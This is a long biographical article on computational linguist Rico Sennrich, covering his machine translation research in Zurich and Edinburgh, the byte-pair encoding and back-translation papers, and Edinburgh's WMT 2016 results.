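# Rico Sennrich: his career from machine translation research in Edinburgh to a professorship in Zurich

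## Education in Zurich, the fellowship in Edinburgh and the turn to neural translation, 2004–2015

Rico Sennrich is a computational linguist and, since February 2026, an associate professor at the University of Zurich. His main field is machine translation, the automatic translation of text between human languages. His best-known work is a 2016 paper, written at the University of Edinburgh with Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch, which adapted an old compression algorithm, byte-pair encoding, to split text into the units that a neural network processes and generates. Sennrich points out in *10 years of Byte-Pair Encoding Tokenization*, a 2026 post on his research blog, that most large language models still use the method. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper its Test-of-Time Award in 2026. The paper addressed a problem that had occupied him since his student days, how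 to translate German words that rarely or never appear in a system's training data.

### How translation systems learn

The kind of translation system he worked on learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their human translations. Parliaments are a common source because they publish the same debates in several languages. Monolingual data, text in one language only, is much easier to find.

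Statistical machine translation, the dominant method until about 2016, combines probabilities estimated by counting in a parallel corpus. Sennrich (2009), in *Syntactically Enriched Statistical Machine Translation from English to German*, starts from the simplest possible version, in which the probability that a sentence T is the translation of a sentence S is

P(T | S) ≈ count(T, S) / count(S).

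If sixty out of a hundred translators chose the same wording for a sentence, that wording would get a probability of 0.6. But whole sentences rarely recur. Sennrich took about a million sentences from the European Parliament as training data and a thousand others as a test, and found only 15 of the thousand in the training data. Individual words recur much more often, and all but 50 of the 28,000 English words in the test also appeared in the training data. With German as the source language, 200 of the 26,000 words did not appear there, including *Luftverkehrsknotenpunkten*, which the parliament's translators had translated simply as "airports".

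Practical systems therefore count smaller units and build sentences from them. A translation model scores how well the pieces match the source, and a language model, which can draw on monolingual data, scores how natural the result sounds. Phrase-based systems translate sequences of words, so they can learn to translate "take the floor" as *das Wort ergreifen* (literally "grab the word"). They are weaker at translating phrases whose parts are separated by other words. The German for "We propose a temporary Commission" is *Wir schlagen eine provisorische Kommission vor*, where any number of words may stand between the two parts of the verb *vorschlagen*. Syntax-based systems use grammatical structure to deal with such cases.

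Neural machine translation uses a single neural network, which takes the source sentence as input and generates the target sentence piece by piece. The design that displaced the statistical systems was the attentional encoder-decoder. Its decoder, the part that generates the translation, reweights the encoded source words before each output symbol.

Researchers compare translation systems with BLEU, an automatic score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a system's translation and a human reference. The main place for such comparisons is WMT, a yearly workshop (a conference since 2016) where research groups translate the same test texts and the organisers rank the results. BLEU scores from 2012 to 2015 are now only of historical interest, because neural systems replaced the statistical systems that produced them, and large language models have since taken over much of the work of those neural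 systems.

### Zurich, Lancaster and Le Mans

According to the CV on the University of Zurich's *Rico Sennrich, Prof. Dr* page, Sennrich studied there from 2004 to 2010 for a master's degree in English language and literature, with minors in computational linguistics and educational science. He spent 2006–2007 as an Erasmus student at Lancaster University in England.

His final thesis, submitted in September 2009 and supervised by Martin Volk, already dealt with the use of syntax in translation from English into German. German marks case, gender and number in word endings, and the English word alone is often not enough to determine the right ending. Sennrich attached grammatical information to the English words, such as the word on which each one depends, and let the system learn translations for the combinations. This information helped, but each combination was rarer than the word alone,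 so the system had fewer examples to learn from. He therefore made it fall back on the plain word wherever evidence for the combination was lacking, which gave a small improvement.

Sennrich did his doctorate from 2010 to 2013 in a project funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF). According to the University of Zurich's *Domain-specific Statistical Machine Translation* page, the project was motivated by companies that wanted translation systems for their own fields but had little training data from those fields. The researchers used mountaineering as their test case, with about 5 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the publications of the Swiss Alpine Club, which were partly parallel in German and French. The project also produced two tools, Bleualign, which finds the matching sentences in two versions of a text, and ParZu, which analyses the grammar of German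 sentences. From 2012 to 2014 Sennrich also worked on a joint project in statistical translation with Finnova, a Swiss maker of banking software.

### The thesis problem: domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means fitting a system to one kind of text when most of the available training data is of another kind. Sennrich's 148-page dissertation, *Domain adaptation for translation models in statistical machine translation* (2013), dealt with two conflicting problems. A small corpus from the right domain leaves many words unknown, but filling the gaps with a large corpus from elsewhere brings in translations that are wrong for the domain. The referees were Volk, his supervisor in 2009, and Holger Schwenk of the University of Le Mans.

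An earlier paper, *Perplexity Minimization for Translation Model Domain Adaptation in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2012), uses the German word *Wort* as an example. In the proceedings of the European Parliament it usually corresponds to "floor", because speakers are repeatedly told that they have the floor. Almost everywhere else it means "word". Adding the proceedings to the training data of a system for Alpine texts expands its vocabulary but also makes it more likely to produce "floor" where that makes no sense.

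The solution is to train a separate translation model on each corpus and to mix them:

p(x | y) = Σ λᵢ pᵢ(x | y), where the weights λᵢ add up to 1.

Here pᵢ(x | y) is the probability that model i assigns to x as a translation of the phrase y. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Alpine model gives "floor" a probability of 0.2 and the parliamentary model gives it 0.8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and "floor" is no longer the more likely choice. If the texts were simply pooled instead, and *Wort* occurred nine times as often in the parliamentary corpus, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

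The weights come from a development set, a small sample of translated text from the target domain. The method extracts phrase pairs from this sample and looks for the weights under which the mixture finds them least surprising. Formally it minimises the cross-entropy

H = −Σ p̃(x, y) log₂ p(x | y),

where p̃(x, y) is the share of each phrase pair in the sample. Perplexity, the word in the paper's title, is 2 to the power of H. If the sample rendered *Wort* as "floor" in three cases out of ten, the best weights for that word alone would be about 0.83 and 0.17, since these bring the mixture to exactly 0.3. In practice all phrase pairs share the same weights, and standard software finds the optimum because the problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. Sennrich also tried putting the weights on the raw counts instead of the probabilities, so that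 a model which had seen a phrase only twice would have less influence than one with thousands of examples. Neither variant was clearly better in translation.

Sennrich called the gains over the best baseline "modest or even inexistent in some settings". With an out-of-domain language model, a system trained only on the Alpine corpus scored 16.8 BLEU on the Alpine texts. Pooling in 86 million words of other text lowered the score to 16.5, while weighting raised it to 17.4. Outside data helped more when Sennrich kept only a tenth of the Alpine corpus, with scores of 15.7 without it, 17.1 with pooling and 17.6 with weighting. He argued for the method because nobody knows in advance whether an extra corpus will help or hurt, and automatic weights avoid a long series of trials. A second experiment, on emergency text messages in Haitian Creole sent after the 2010 earthquake, supports this argument.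 When the number of models rose from two to ten, a rival method that kept the models separate and picked the best-scoring phrase from any of them fell from 33.2 to 24.3 BLEU, while the weighted mixtures stayed between 33.5 and 33.8.

From September to December 2012 Sennrich was in Le Mans, at the computer science laboratory where Schwenk worked. With the methods of the time, a company with several kinds of text would have needed a separate adapted system for each. *A Multi-Domain Translation Model Framework for Statistical Machine Translation* (Sennrich, Schwenk and Aransa, 2013) describes a design meant to avoid this. The component models stay separate until a text arrives for translation, and the system computes the mixture only then, so one installation can serve several domains, each with its own weights. Schwenk had also been early in using neural networks for translation. Sennrich's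 2016 teaching slides, *Neural Machine Translation*, cite work by Schwenk from 2006 on adding a neural language model to a statistical system.

### Syntax-based translation in Edinburgh

In 2013 Sennrich moved to the University of Edinburgh on an SNSF mobility fellowship, which supports young researchers from Switzerland abroad. His topic was the fluency of syntax-based translation. Philip Williams and Philipp Koehn had already built an English-to-German system there on Moses, an open-source toolkit for statistical translation, and described it in *GHKM Rule Extraction and Scope-3 Parsing in Moses* (2012). Both were now his colleagues, as were Maria Nadejde, Matthias Huck and Eva Hasler.

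The system was meant to fix what phrase-based translation did badly in German, namely verbs far from the words they belong to, endings that must agree, and long compounds. It took the English sentence as a plain string of words and built the German sentence as a grammatical tree. A rule in such a system can pair "propose X" with *schlagen X vor*, where X is a noun phrase of any length, and so produce both parts of the verb however many words separate them.

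Rules of this type require a grammatical analysis of all the German training sentences. Williams, Sennrich and colleagues (2014), in *Edinburgh's Syntax-Based Systems at WMT 2014*, tried four parsers, and Sennrich's ParZu from Zurich did best, with 19.1 BLEU against 18.3 to 18.6 for the others. They then split compounds into their parts. *Bundesberufungsgericht* (federal appeals court) became a small tree with *gericht* (court) as its head and the other segments below it, which kept the segments together in the sentence until the system rejoined them. They also added hard grammatical constraints, such as a ban on accusative objects in passive clauses. These and a few smaller changes raised the score to 20.1.

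A year later Williams, Sennrich and colleagues (2015), in *Edinburgh's Syntax-Based Systems at WMT 2015*, raised the English–German system's score from 21.4 to 24.0 BLEU on a new test set. The largest gain, one point, came from a language model by Sennrich, a small neural network that predicts each word from its neighbours in the grammatical tree, whereas an ordinary language model uses the words just before it. On an earlier test set, Sennrich's model cut the number of clauses with more than one subject from 152 to 32. A special treatment of split verbs such as *vorschlagen* added another 0.4 points but came too late for the competition.

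The system was designed to get German grammar right, but verbs were still a main source of error. The team corrected 100 of its German sentences by hand and counted an average of 3.8 errors per sentence; only 12 sentences had none. The most frequent error was a wrong choice of verb, with 41 cases. The team also found 33 verbs in the wrong place, 30 with the wrong inflection and nine compounds joined incorrectly. Williams and colleagues warned that such counts are subjective and that the sample was small.

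### Spring 2015: Montreal's output

In spring 2015 a group in Montreal entered a neural system in the WMT competition. Its translations were public immediately, months before human judgements of their quality, and Sennrich compared them with Edinburgh's. His 2026 blog post reproduces two of the sentences.

| System | "We are expecting there to be a significant amount of cancellations." | "The reception centre for refugees in Harburg is full-to-bursting." |
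|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, phrase-based | Wir erwarten, dass es eine signifikante Menge von Absagen. | Das Aufnahmezentrum für Flüchtlinge in Harburg ist voll zum Platzen. |
| Edinburgh, syntax-based | Wir erwarten, dass es eine erhebliche Menge Absagen wird. | Das Aufnahmezentrum für Flüchtlinge in Harburg ist full-to-bursting. |
| Montreal, neural | Wir erwarten, dass es eine beträchtliche Anzahl von Annullierungen gibt. | Das Rezeption für die Flüchtlinge in Harburg ist full-to-bursting. |

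A German clause that begins with *dass* ("that") has its verb at the end. In the first sentence, the phrase-based system left out the verb. The syntax-based system ended with the auxiliary *wird* ("will") but left out the main verb. Only the neural system completed the clause, with *es ... gibt* ("there is"), and it used no parser or hand-written constraints on German grammar.

In the second sentence the ranking is reversed. Both Edinburgh systems correctly translated "reception centre" with the compound *Aufnahmezentrum*. Montreal's produced *Rezeption*, the word for a hotel's front desk, with the wrong article, and omitted "centre". It also left "full-to-bursting" in English, as did the syntax-based system. Sennrich attributed the damaged compounds to the limited vocabulary of neural systems. A network of that time worked with a fixed list of words, and no list can hold all German compounds,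 because speakers form new ones freely.

Sennrich concluded that the vocabulary limit was a real defect, which a reader could spot within minutes, and that a method able to compete with the established ones despite such a defect could overtake them once somebody fixed it. The first sentence counted against his own line of work, since it showed a new method doing better at what the syntax-based system was designed for. The second sentence gave him a problem he knew well, because he had spent the previous years splitting German compounds and putting them back together.

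Two sentences prove little, and Sennrich chose them eleven years later, with hindsight. But verbs were also among the most frequent errors in the Edinburgh team's own 2015 count, so at least the first example was not an isolated case. The decision carried some risk because neural translation had not yet matched the best results, few groups worked on it, and there was little documentation. Sennrich recalls that it felt bad "on some level" to put aside the toolkits he had become an expert in.

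Switching to neural translation was easier in Edinburgh than it would have been in most places. The group already had prepared data, baseline systems and evaluation scripts from its earlier work. It also had experience with neural language models from the syntax-based system and, almost more important in Sennrich's view, four NVIDIA graphics processors for training networks. He could also build on existing neural translation code instead of writing his own.

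His fellowship ended in 2015 and he stayed in Edinburgh as a research associate. His talks turned to neural translation at about the same time. According to the list on his University of Zurich page, he spoke on syntax-based machine translation in Konstanz on 21 December 2015, and on recent advances in neural machine translation at Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris on 21 January 2016.

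## Subword units and back-translation: the two 2016 papers with Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch

Sennrich began his work on neural translation with the vocabulary limit he had noticed in Montreal's output. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) describes a network that works with pieces of words instead of whole words. A companion paper, *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015), describes how to train the same kind of network on text that has no human translation. Both papers appeared as preprints in 2015 and were published in 2016.

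### The co-authors and Samsung

Alexandra Birch and Barry Haddow were researchers in Edinburgh's School of Informatics, and both had come to the field indirectly. Birch studied computer science in South Africa and worked as a programmer in Spain, where learning Spanish made her curious about language. She then took a master's degree and a doctorate in Edinburgh. In Aveni's *Meet the People*, an undated interview, she recalls leading a project on "some basic limitations" of neural models and says it quickly produced influential papers. She does not name them, but the description fits the two 2016 papers. According to her web page, Birch is now professor of multilingual natural language processing in Edinburgh and chief scientist of Aveni, a company she co-founded that builds language software for the finance industry.

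Haddow has a doctorate in mathematical physics and spent five years at a software consultancy before moving to Edinburgh to study artificial intelligence, as he says in Aveni's *Meet the people*. When the two papers appeared, he was also coordinating HimL, a €3 million European medical translation project included in his University of Edinburgh project list. The university's *Barry Haddow* (2024) page lists him as a senior research fellow. He has also worked for Aveni since 2019.

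The three did the research for both papers in cooperation with Samsung's research institute in Poland, with funding from QT21, a European Union project on machine translation. The cooperation with Samsung continued for several years. *The Samsung and University of Edinburgh’s submission to IWSLT17* (Przybysz, Chochowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a joint competition entry that used back-translated data to translate TED talks. *Samsung and University of Edinburgh’s System for the IWSLT 2019* (Wetesko, Chochowski and colleagues, 2019) describes another joint entry, for English to Czech.

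### Why a fixed vocabulary was not enough

A neural translation network stores a vector of numbers for every word it can take as input and computes a probability for every word it can output. Each extra word makes the network larger and slower, so researchers usually limited the vocabulary to 30,000 to 50,000 words and replaced all other words with the same placeholder for "unknown word". The German half of the training data for the subword paper contained 1.75 million different words.

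In a lecture from *Machine Translation*, Sennrich (2018) notes that 50,000 words cover 95% of a text, which is good enough only if automatic scores are all that matter, because rare words tend to carry much of the information. In one of his examples, a network with a fixed vocabulary translated all of "The indoor temperature is very pleasant" except "indoor temperature", which it replaced with a placeholder.

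The usual remedy was a back-off dictionary. Wherever the network produced a placeholder, the system looked up the corresponding source word in a bilingual dictionary, or copied it unchanged if the dictionary had no entry. In the example this gave *Innenpool*, an indoor pool. Dictionary lookup works only if one source word corresponds to one target word, which is often not the case for German compounds, and copying a name fails when the target language uses a different alphabet.

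Sennrich and colleagues started from the observation that a competent translator can often translate a new word because its parts are familiar. Among 100 rare words from their German data, they found 56 compounds, 21 names, six loanwords and five regular derivations such as *süßlich* ("sweetish"). Most of the 100 could in principle be translated piece by piece.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

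Their first attempt kept the most frequent words whole and split the rest into pairs of letters. It worked, but Sennrich found it inelegant, because a word just below the frequency cut-off became a long string of fragments even if it consisted of frequent parts. He wanted short codes for frequent words and longer ones for rare words. When he considered how to design an algorithm for this, he realised that he was describing data compression and that a suitable method might already exist.

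Philip Gage published byte-pair encoding (BPE) in 1994. It repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file with a byte that the file does not use. In the example on Sennrich's 2016 slides, *aaabdaaabac* becomes *ZabdZabac*, then *ZYdZYac* and finally *XdXac*, going from eleven symbols to five.

The version for words merges characters instead of bytes:

1. List all words in the training text with their frequencies, and write each as a sequence of characters plus a mark for the end of the word (here "·").
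2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols inside the words, weighted by the frequency of each word.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and add the merge to a list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the desired length.

The paper includes a short program that does this for a toy dictionary in which *low* occurs five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. At the start, *e* and *s* appear next to each other nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. Two other pairs are just as frequent, and the program merges whichever of the three it counted first. LMU's *BytePair encoding (BPE)*, a set of teaching slides from Munich, lists the ten resulting merges.

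| Merge | Pair | Count | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t ·, w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est ·, w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | n e w est·, w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w ·, lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low ·, low e r · |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne w est· |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new est· |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
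| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi d est· |

The word *lowest* is not in the dictionary. To segment it, the system splits it into *l o w e s t ·* and goes through the list of merges in order. The first three produce *est·*, the next two produce *low*, and none of the others applies. The result is *low* + *est*, two units that appeared in other words during training.

Sennrich and his co-authors learned the merges once, from the training text, and applied that fixed list to any new text, whereas a compression program builds a new code for every file and could encode the same word differently each time. They also ruled out merges across word boundaries. Other researchers had proposed Huffman coding, another compression method, for neural translation at about the same time. But Huffman codes for similar words have nothing in common, so a network cannot infer anything about a new word from its code.

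The vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, here 11 + 10 = 21. Only the number of merges has to be chosen. Sennrich's slides in *NMT* show its effect on the sentence "the indoor temperature is very pleasant". With 300 symbols, the sentence is split into single letters. With 10,300, it becomes *the in+door temper+ature is very pleasant*, and with 50,300, every word stays whole.

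### The tests on German and Russian

BPE increased the length of the German training text by only about 12%, from 100 million to 112 million symbols, and cut the number of different symbols from 1.75 million to 63,000. Splitting everything into single characters would have made the text five and a half times as long. Morfessor, a program that divides words into meaningful parts, still left 544,000 different symbols, far too many for a network.

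Sennrich and colleagues trained each network for about a week on 4.2 million English–German sentence pairs and tested it on newstest2015, the news texts from the 2015 WMT competition. Besides BLEU, they reported an F1 score for single words, which combines precision (the share of the system's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference words that the system produced). In the table, "rare" means outside the 50,000 most frequent words, and "unseen" means absent from the training data. The neural systems' F1 scores come from ensembles of eight models.

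| English–German system | BLEU, single model | BLEU, ensemble of 8 | F1, rare words | F1, unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words with back-off dictionary | 22.0 | 24.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Character bigrams (pairs of letters) | 22.8 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 30.9 |
| BPE, learned separately per language | 21.5 | 24.5 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Joint BPE | 22.8 | 24.7 | 41.8 | 33.6 |
| Syntax-based system (not neural) | 24.4 | – | 46.0 | 37.7 |

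Joint BPE, which learns one list of merges from both languages, was the best neural system on rare words, but the character bigrams that BPE was meant to improve on had the best ensemble BLEU. The margin of 0.6 is not strong evidence for either method, because single models in these experiments differed by up to 1 BLEU on the development data. Joint BPE was also ahead on chrF3, a score based on matching letter sequences. The experiment is good evidence for subword units in general, but the case for BPE in particular rested more on its simplicity.

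On unseen German words, the dictionary did better than any of the subword systems, because many of these words are names, which can usually be copied from English unchanged. That advantage disappears in Russian, which uses a different alphabet. The F1 score for unseen Russian words rose from 6.6 with the dictionary to 18.3 with joint BPE, the score for rare words from 26.5 to 29.7, and ensemble BLEU from 22.8 to 24.1. Character bigrams also reached 24.1 BLEU, and a phrase-based system scored slightly higher, at 24.3.

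The team also found that a larger vocabulary can reduce accuracy on rare words. They gave one network separate symbols for 500,000 German words and used letter pairs only for the rest. Its accuracy fell steeply for the rarest of these words, which had occurred only twice in training, and recovered for the even rarer words that were split into letter pairs. A network with only 50,000 whole words did not have this dip. Two examples are too few to learn a word from, but the word's letter pairs also occur in many other words.

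The subword units need not make linguistic sense. Joint BPE correctly translated "health research institutes" as *Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute* from the units *Gesundheits*, *forsch*, *ungsin* and *stitute*, even though the word for "institute" is split between the last two. The dictionary system produced only *Forschungsinstitute*, leaving out "health". When the network had not learned a word, it sometimes invented one that resembled a loanword, such as *Asinin-Situation* for "asinine situation".

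Learning the merges jointly matters most for names. With separate lists, the same name can break at different points in the two languages, and the network then learns false correspondences. As a result, *rakfisk*, a Norwegian fish dish, became *prafisk* in Russian. To build the joint list, the team converted the Russian text into Latin letters, learned the merges, and converted them back into Cyrillic.

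### Two rejections

Sennrich and colleagues posted the subword paper on 31 August 2015 and revised it four times by 10 June 2016. During that time, the journal TACL rejected it, then the conference NAACL rejected it, and finally the 2016 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Berlin accepted it. Sennrich suspects that the reviewers were experts in phrase-based translation with little experience of neural systems. His account of their objections, written ten years later, is partly a defence and partly a list of his own mistakes.

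One reviewer wanted comparisons with the many existing programs for splitting words into meaningful parts. Sennrich still considers such comparisons uninteresting because those programs did not limit the number of different parts, and so did not solve his problem. He concedes that the paper had not explained this well enough, and each new version emphasized the fixed vocabulary more.

Another complaint was that the results were not the best available, and here Sennrich concedes more. One badly chosen training setting had left the team's first baseline about 1 BLEU behind earlier neural systems, which gave readers a reason to distrust the comparison. He also accepts that neural translation had not yet overtaken the older methods for English–German. In the published version, the best ensemble, which combined eight models, beat Edinburgh's syntax-based system in BLEU by 25.3 to 24.4 but still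 scored lower on chrF3. Sennrich argues that reviewers should reward the exploration of new approaches as well as improvements to the leading one.

The objection that frustrated Sennrich most came from a reviewer who did not see how a system with a fixed list of subwords could produce every possible word. It can, because single characters stay on the list and the network can spell out any word with them. He and his co-authors had explained this in their reply to the reviewers, but among many less important points, and Sennrich now advises keeping such replies short. A character that is missing from the list does remain unknown, such as the first letter of the invented word *powest* in National Taiwan University's *Tokenization* (2024), a lecture that uses the same toy dictionary. With millions of training sentences this hardly ever happens.

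### Back-translation

The other paper dealt with monolingual data. Statistical systems benefited from such data through their language models, whereas neural systems learned from parallel data alone. For German, the WMT organisers supplied 160 million monolingual sentences but only 4.2 million English–German pairs. A group that included researchers from Montreal had attached a separately trained language model to a neural translation system, but this raised its German–English score on an older test set only from 23.6 to 24.0 BLEU.

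Sennrich and colleagues argued that a separate language model was unnecessary. Like a language model, the decoder already predicts each word from the words before it, but it also uses the source sentence. It could therefore learn directly from monolingual sentences if something took the place of the missing source text.

The simplest stand-in is a dummy source sentence consisting of one meaningless symbol, so the network has to predict the target words from each other. This improved English–German translation by 0.4 BLEU for a single model and 1.0 for an ensemble on newstest2015. Too many dummy examples train the network to ignore the source sentence, so the team could not add more than one for each real example without losing quality.

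Back-translation supplies a real source sentence, though an imperfect one. To improve an English–German system, the team translated 3.6 million German sentences into English with a German–English system and added the resulting pairs to the training data as if they were human translations. The machine's errors appear only in the English input, so the German that the network learns to produce is still human text.

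This raised English–German from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU for a single model, compared with 24.4 for the syntax-based system. For German–English, the score rose from 26.7 to 30.4, and an ensemble of four models reached 31.6, compared with 29.3 for the best earlier system. The two papers depended on each other here, because subword units let the network represent any new word in the additional text. The earlier experiment with a language model had discarded sentences with too many unknown words.

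Nicola Bertoldi and Marcello Federico had already tried back-translation for statistical translation in 2009, as had a group that included Holger Schwenk, later a referee of Sennrich's dissertation, in 2011. But when the Edinburgh team gave the same synthetic data to a phrase-based statistical system and a neural one, the phrase-based system gained only 0.7 BLEU on news texts, while the neural system gained 2.9. Part of the reason is that a neural network can memorise a small training set, and extra examples delay this. For Turkish–English, which had only 320,000 sentence pairs, back-translating the English side of the existing pairs brought an average gain of 1.7 BLEU, compared with 2.7 for new English text.

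To test whether bad back-translations might do harm, the team translated the same German sentences into English with three systems of different quality and trained an English–German system on each set of translations.

| Quality of the German–English system (BLEU) | Resulting English–German system (BLEU) |
|---|---|
| no back-translation | 23.6 |
| 22.3 | 26.0 |
| 25.0 | 26.5 |
| 28.3 | 26.6 |

A six-point difference between the back-translations thus changed the final system's score by only 0.6 points, and even the worst of the three brought most of the gain. A group could use a fast, mediocre system for back-translation. However, the experiment covers one language pair with plenty of parallel data, so it does not show how poor a system can be and still help when training data is scarce.

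These scores, too, are now historical, since the networks behind them gave way to the transformer, a design from 2017.

### The afterlife of BPE

The subword method has remained in use longer than the networks for which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch developed it. According to Aveni (2026), the original transformer used subwords, and GPT, Llama and Mistral use them today. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, made BPE popular. Many later systems start from bytes instead of characters. Sennrich writes that this makes perfect sense for multilingual models because it keeps the vocabulary small, but that in 2015 he did not expect such models to become effective so soon.

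ACL (2026) gave the paper one of its three Test-of-Time Awards for work from 2016. Researchers had cited it more than 11,800 times by then, according to the University of Zurich's *Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) Honours UZH Professor* (2026). Birch told the University of Edinburgh (2026) that tokenization, which cuts text into the symbols that a model reads and writes, had "felt like plumbing" at the time. Haddow says in Aveni's announcement that the method has lasted because it combines simplicity, speed and quality in a way that more principled alternatives have struggled to beat at scale.

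Sennrich ends his retrospective with complaints about tokenization, reproducing a list by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who blames it for language models' trouble with spelling, reversing strings, simple arithmetic and languages other than English. In the toy example, a model that receives *low* as one symbol does not receive its three letters separately, which makes spelling harder. Sennrich adds that companies charge for language models by the token, so speakers of languages that need more tokens for the same content pay more. He did not foresee this either, and has since worked on Parity-Aware BPE, a variant meant to reduce the disparity.

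## Edinburgh's entries in the WMT competitions and the Nematus toolkit, 2016–2017

Sennrich remained a research associate in Edinburgh until 2017. Besides the work with Samsung, his University of Zurich page lists three EU-funded projects for these years: QT21, TraMOOC (translation of online courses) and SUMMA (monitoring of news media in many languages). HimL, the medical translation project that Haddow coordinated, is not listed but also paid for part of the work described here.

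The two 2016 papers had mostly compared Edinburgh's networks with each other and with older published results. At WMT, the networks were compared directly with other teams' systems, and human judges evaluated the translations.

### The 2016 entry, step by step

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, describe systems for eight translation directions, from English into Czech, German, Romanian and Russian and back. All were attentional encoder-decoders that used BPE subwords and were trained partly on back-translated news. The German–English BLEU scores, which like all those in this section are now historical, show what each addition contributed.

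| German–English system | BLEU, 2015 test set | BLEU, 2016 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| + back-translated data | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| + ensemble | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| + right-to-left reranking | 32.1 | 38.6 |

Back-translation brought by far the largest gain, 7.7 points on the 2016 texts but only 3.5 on the 2015 texts. The paper's text puts the gains for German at 3.4 to 5.7 points, which does not match its results table. The team added 4.2 million synthetic sentence pairs, as many as it had from human translation. One graphics card could back-translate about 200,000 sentences a day, so producing them all on one card would take three weeks.

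The gains from synthetic data shrank as more was added. In Czech–English, the first 2.5 million back-translated sentences raised the score from 25.3 to 29.4, and another 7.5 million raised it only to 30.1.

An ensemble combines several models' predictions for each output symbol. Edinburgh's software used the geometric average of their probabilities, which makes a symbol unlikely to be chosen if any one model gives it a very low probability. In an invented example, one model gives "floor" a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.1, while both give "word" 0.3. "Floor" has the higher ordinary average, 0.4 to 0.3, but "word" has the higher geometric average, because √(0.7 × 0.1) is about 0.26 and √(0.3 × 0.3) is 0.3. Ensembles work best with separately trained models, which make different mistakes. The team lacked the computing power to train models separately in 2016, so it combined the last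 four saved versions from a single training run.

Sennrich and his co-authors noticed that the decoder occasionally chose a word because it fitted the preceding words, regardless of the source sentence. To address this through reranking, they trained further networks that produce the translation from the last word to the first. The main ensemble generated its 50 best translations of a sentence, the right-to-left ensemble calculated the probability of each, and the system picked the one with the best combined score. This score reflected how well each word fitted the words on both sides of it.

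Some of this gain could have come simply from adding a second training run. The team did not test this, but cited Lemao Liu and colleagues, who had independently developed the same idea and found that combining a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one worked better than combining two left-to-right models.

### Romanian and the problem of small data

For Romanian the team had only 600,000 sentence pairs, a seventh of the German amount, and the networks overfitted, memorising the training sentences. To prevent this, the team used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any of them. They dropped whole words with a probability of 0.1 and other units with a probability of 0.2. Switching off different units at every word would disrupt the state that a recurrent network passes from word to word, so the team kept the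 same units off for a whole sentence, a method proposed by Yarin Gal.

Dropout raised the Romanian–English score from 22.7 to 27.8. Removing the accents and other marks on Romanian letters, which the training texts used inconsistently, raised it to 29.2, back-translation to 33.3 and an ensemble to 33.9. Dropout gave the largest gain, 5.1 points against 4.1 for back-translation, but this may be partly because it was added first and both methods reduce overfitting. From English to Romanian, back-translation gave the larger gain on the development data. For English–German, with 8 million training pairs, dropout had brought no improvement after ten days of training.

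### What the human judges found

Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) describe how the organisers produced the official ranking in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*. Judges from 33 research groups ranked up to five anonymous machine translations of a sentence at a time, with the source sentence and a human translation in view. The organisers turned these rankings into 569,287 comparisons between pairs of systems. They then recalculated the order 1,000 times from random samples of the data, which gave each system a range of plausible ranks. Systems with overlapping ranges formed a cluster and counted as tied.

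| Direction | Rank in Edinburgh's paper | Organisers' range | Organisers' cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1 of 20 | 1 | first, alone |
| Czech–English | 1 of 12 | 1 | first, alone |
| English–German | 1 of 15 | 1 | first, alone |
| German–English | 1 of 10 | 1 | first, alone |
| English–Romanian | 1–2 of 12 | 1–2 | first, with one other |
| Romanian–English | 2 of 7 | 1–2 | first, with one other |
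| Russian–English | 5 of 10 | 4–5 | first, with four others |
| English–Russian | 2–5 of 12 | 2–5 | second, with three others |

Sennrich and his co-authors counted five first places for Edinburgh, including ties. The organisers' clusters gave it seven, and the conference slides, WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), also list four outright wins and three ties. The lower count is fairer for Russian–English, where the leading system had a rank range of 1–2 and Edinburgh's had a range of 4–5. The two shared a cluster only because overlapping ranges linked them through the systems in between.

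The team also counted its system as the best constrained one, alone or tied, in seven directions, all except Russian–English. A joint entry with Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland, which Sennrich also co-authored, led in that direction. It used Edinburgh's neural models inside a phrase-based system. For English–Romanian, Edinburgh's system tied with one that combined entries from the QT21 and HimL projects and also included Edinburgh's models.

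Edinburgh clearly lost only in English–Russian, where a rule-based system from the company PROMT won with a score of 0.79 from the human judges, against 0.30 for the next best system. Edinburgh had the highest BLEU score. Bojar and colleagues found that BLEU underrates rule-based systems in particular and concluded that a fair comparison between different kinds of system needs human judges.

These judges came from the competing groups, and Haddow was both a member of the Edinburgh team and an organiser, so the judging was not entirely independent. The judges' agreement with each other was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the organisers also ran a separate evaluation with paid online workers for seven translation directions, and its results correlated with the official scores at 0.92 or more in each.

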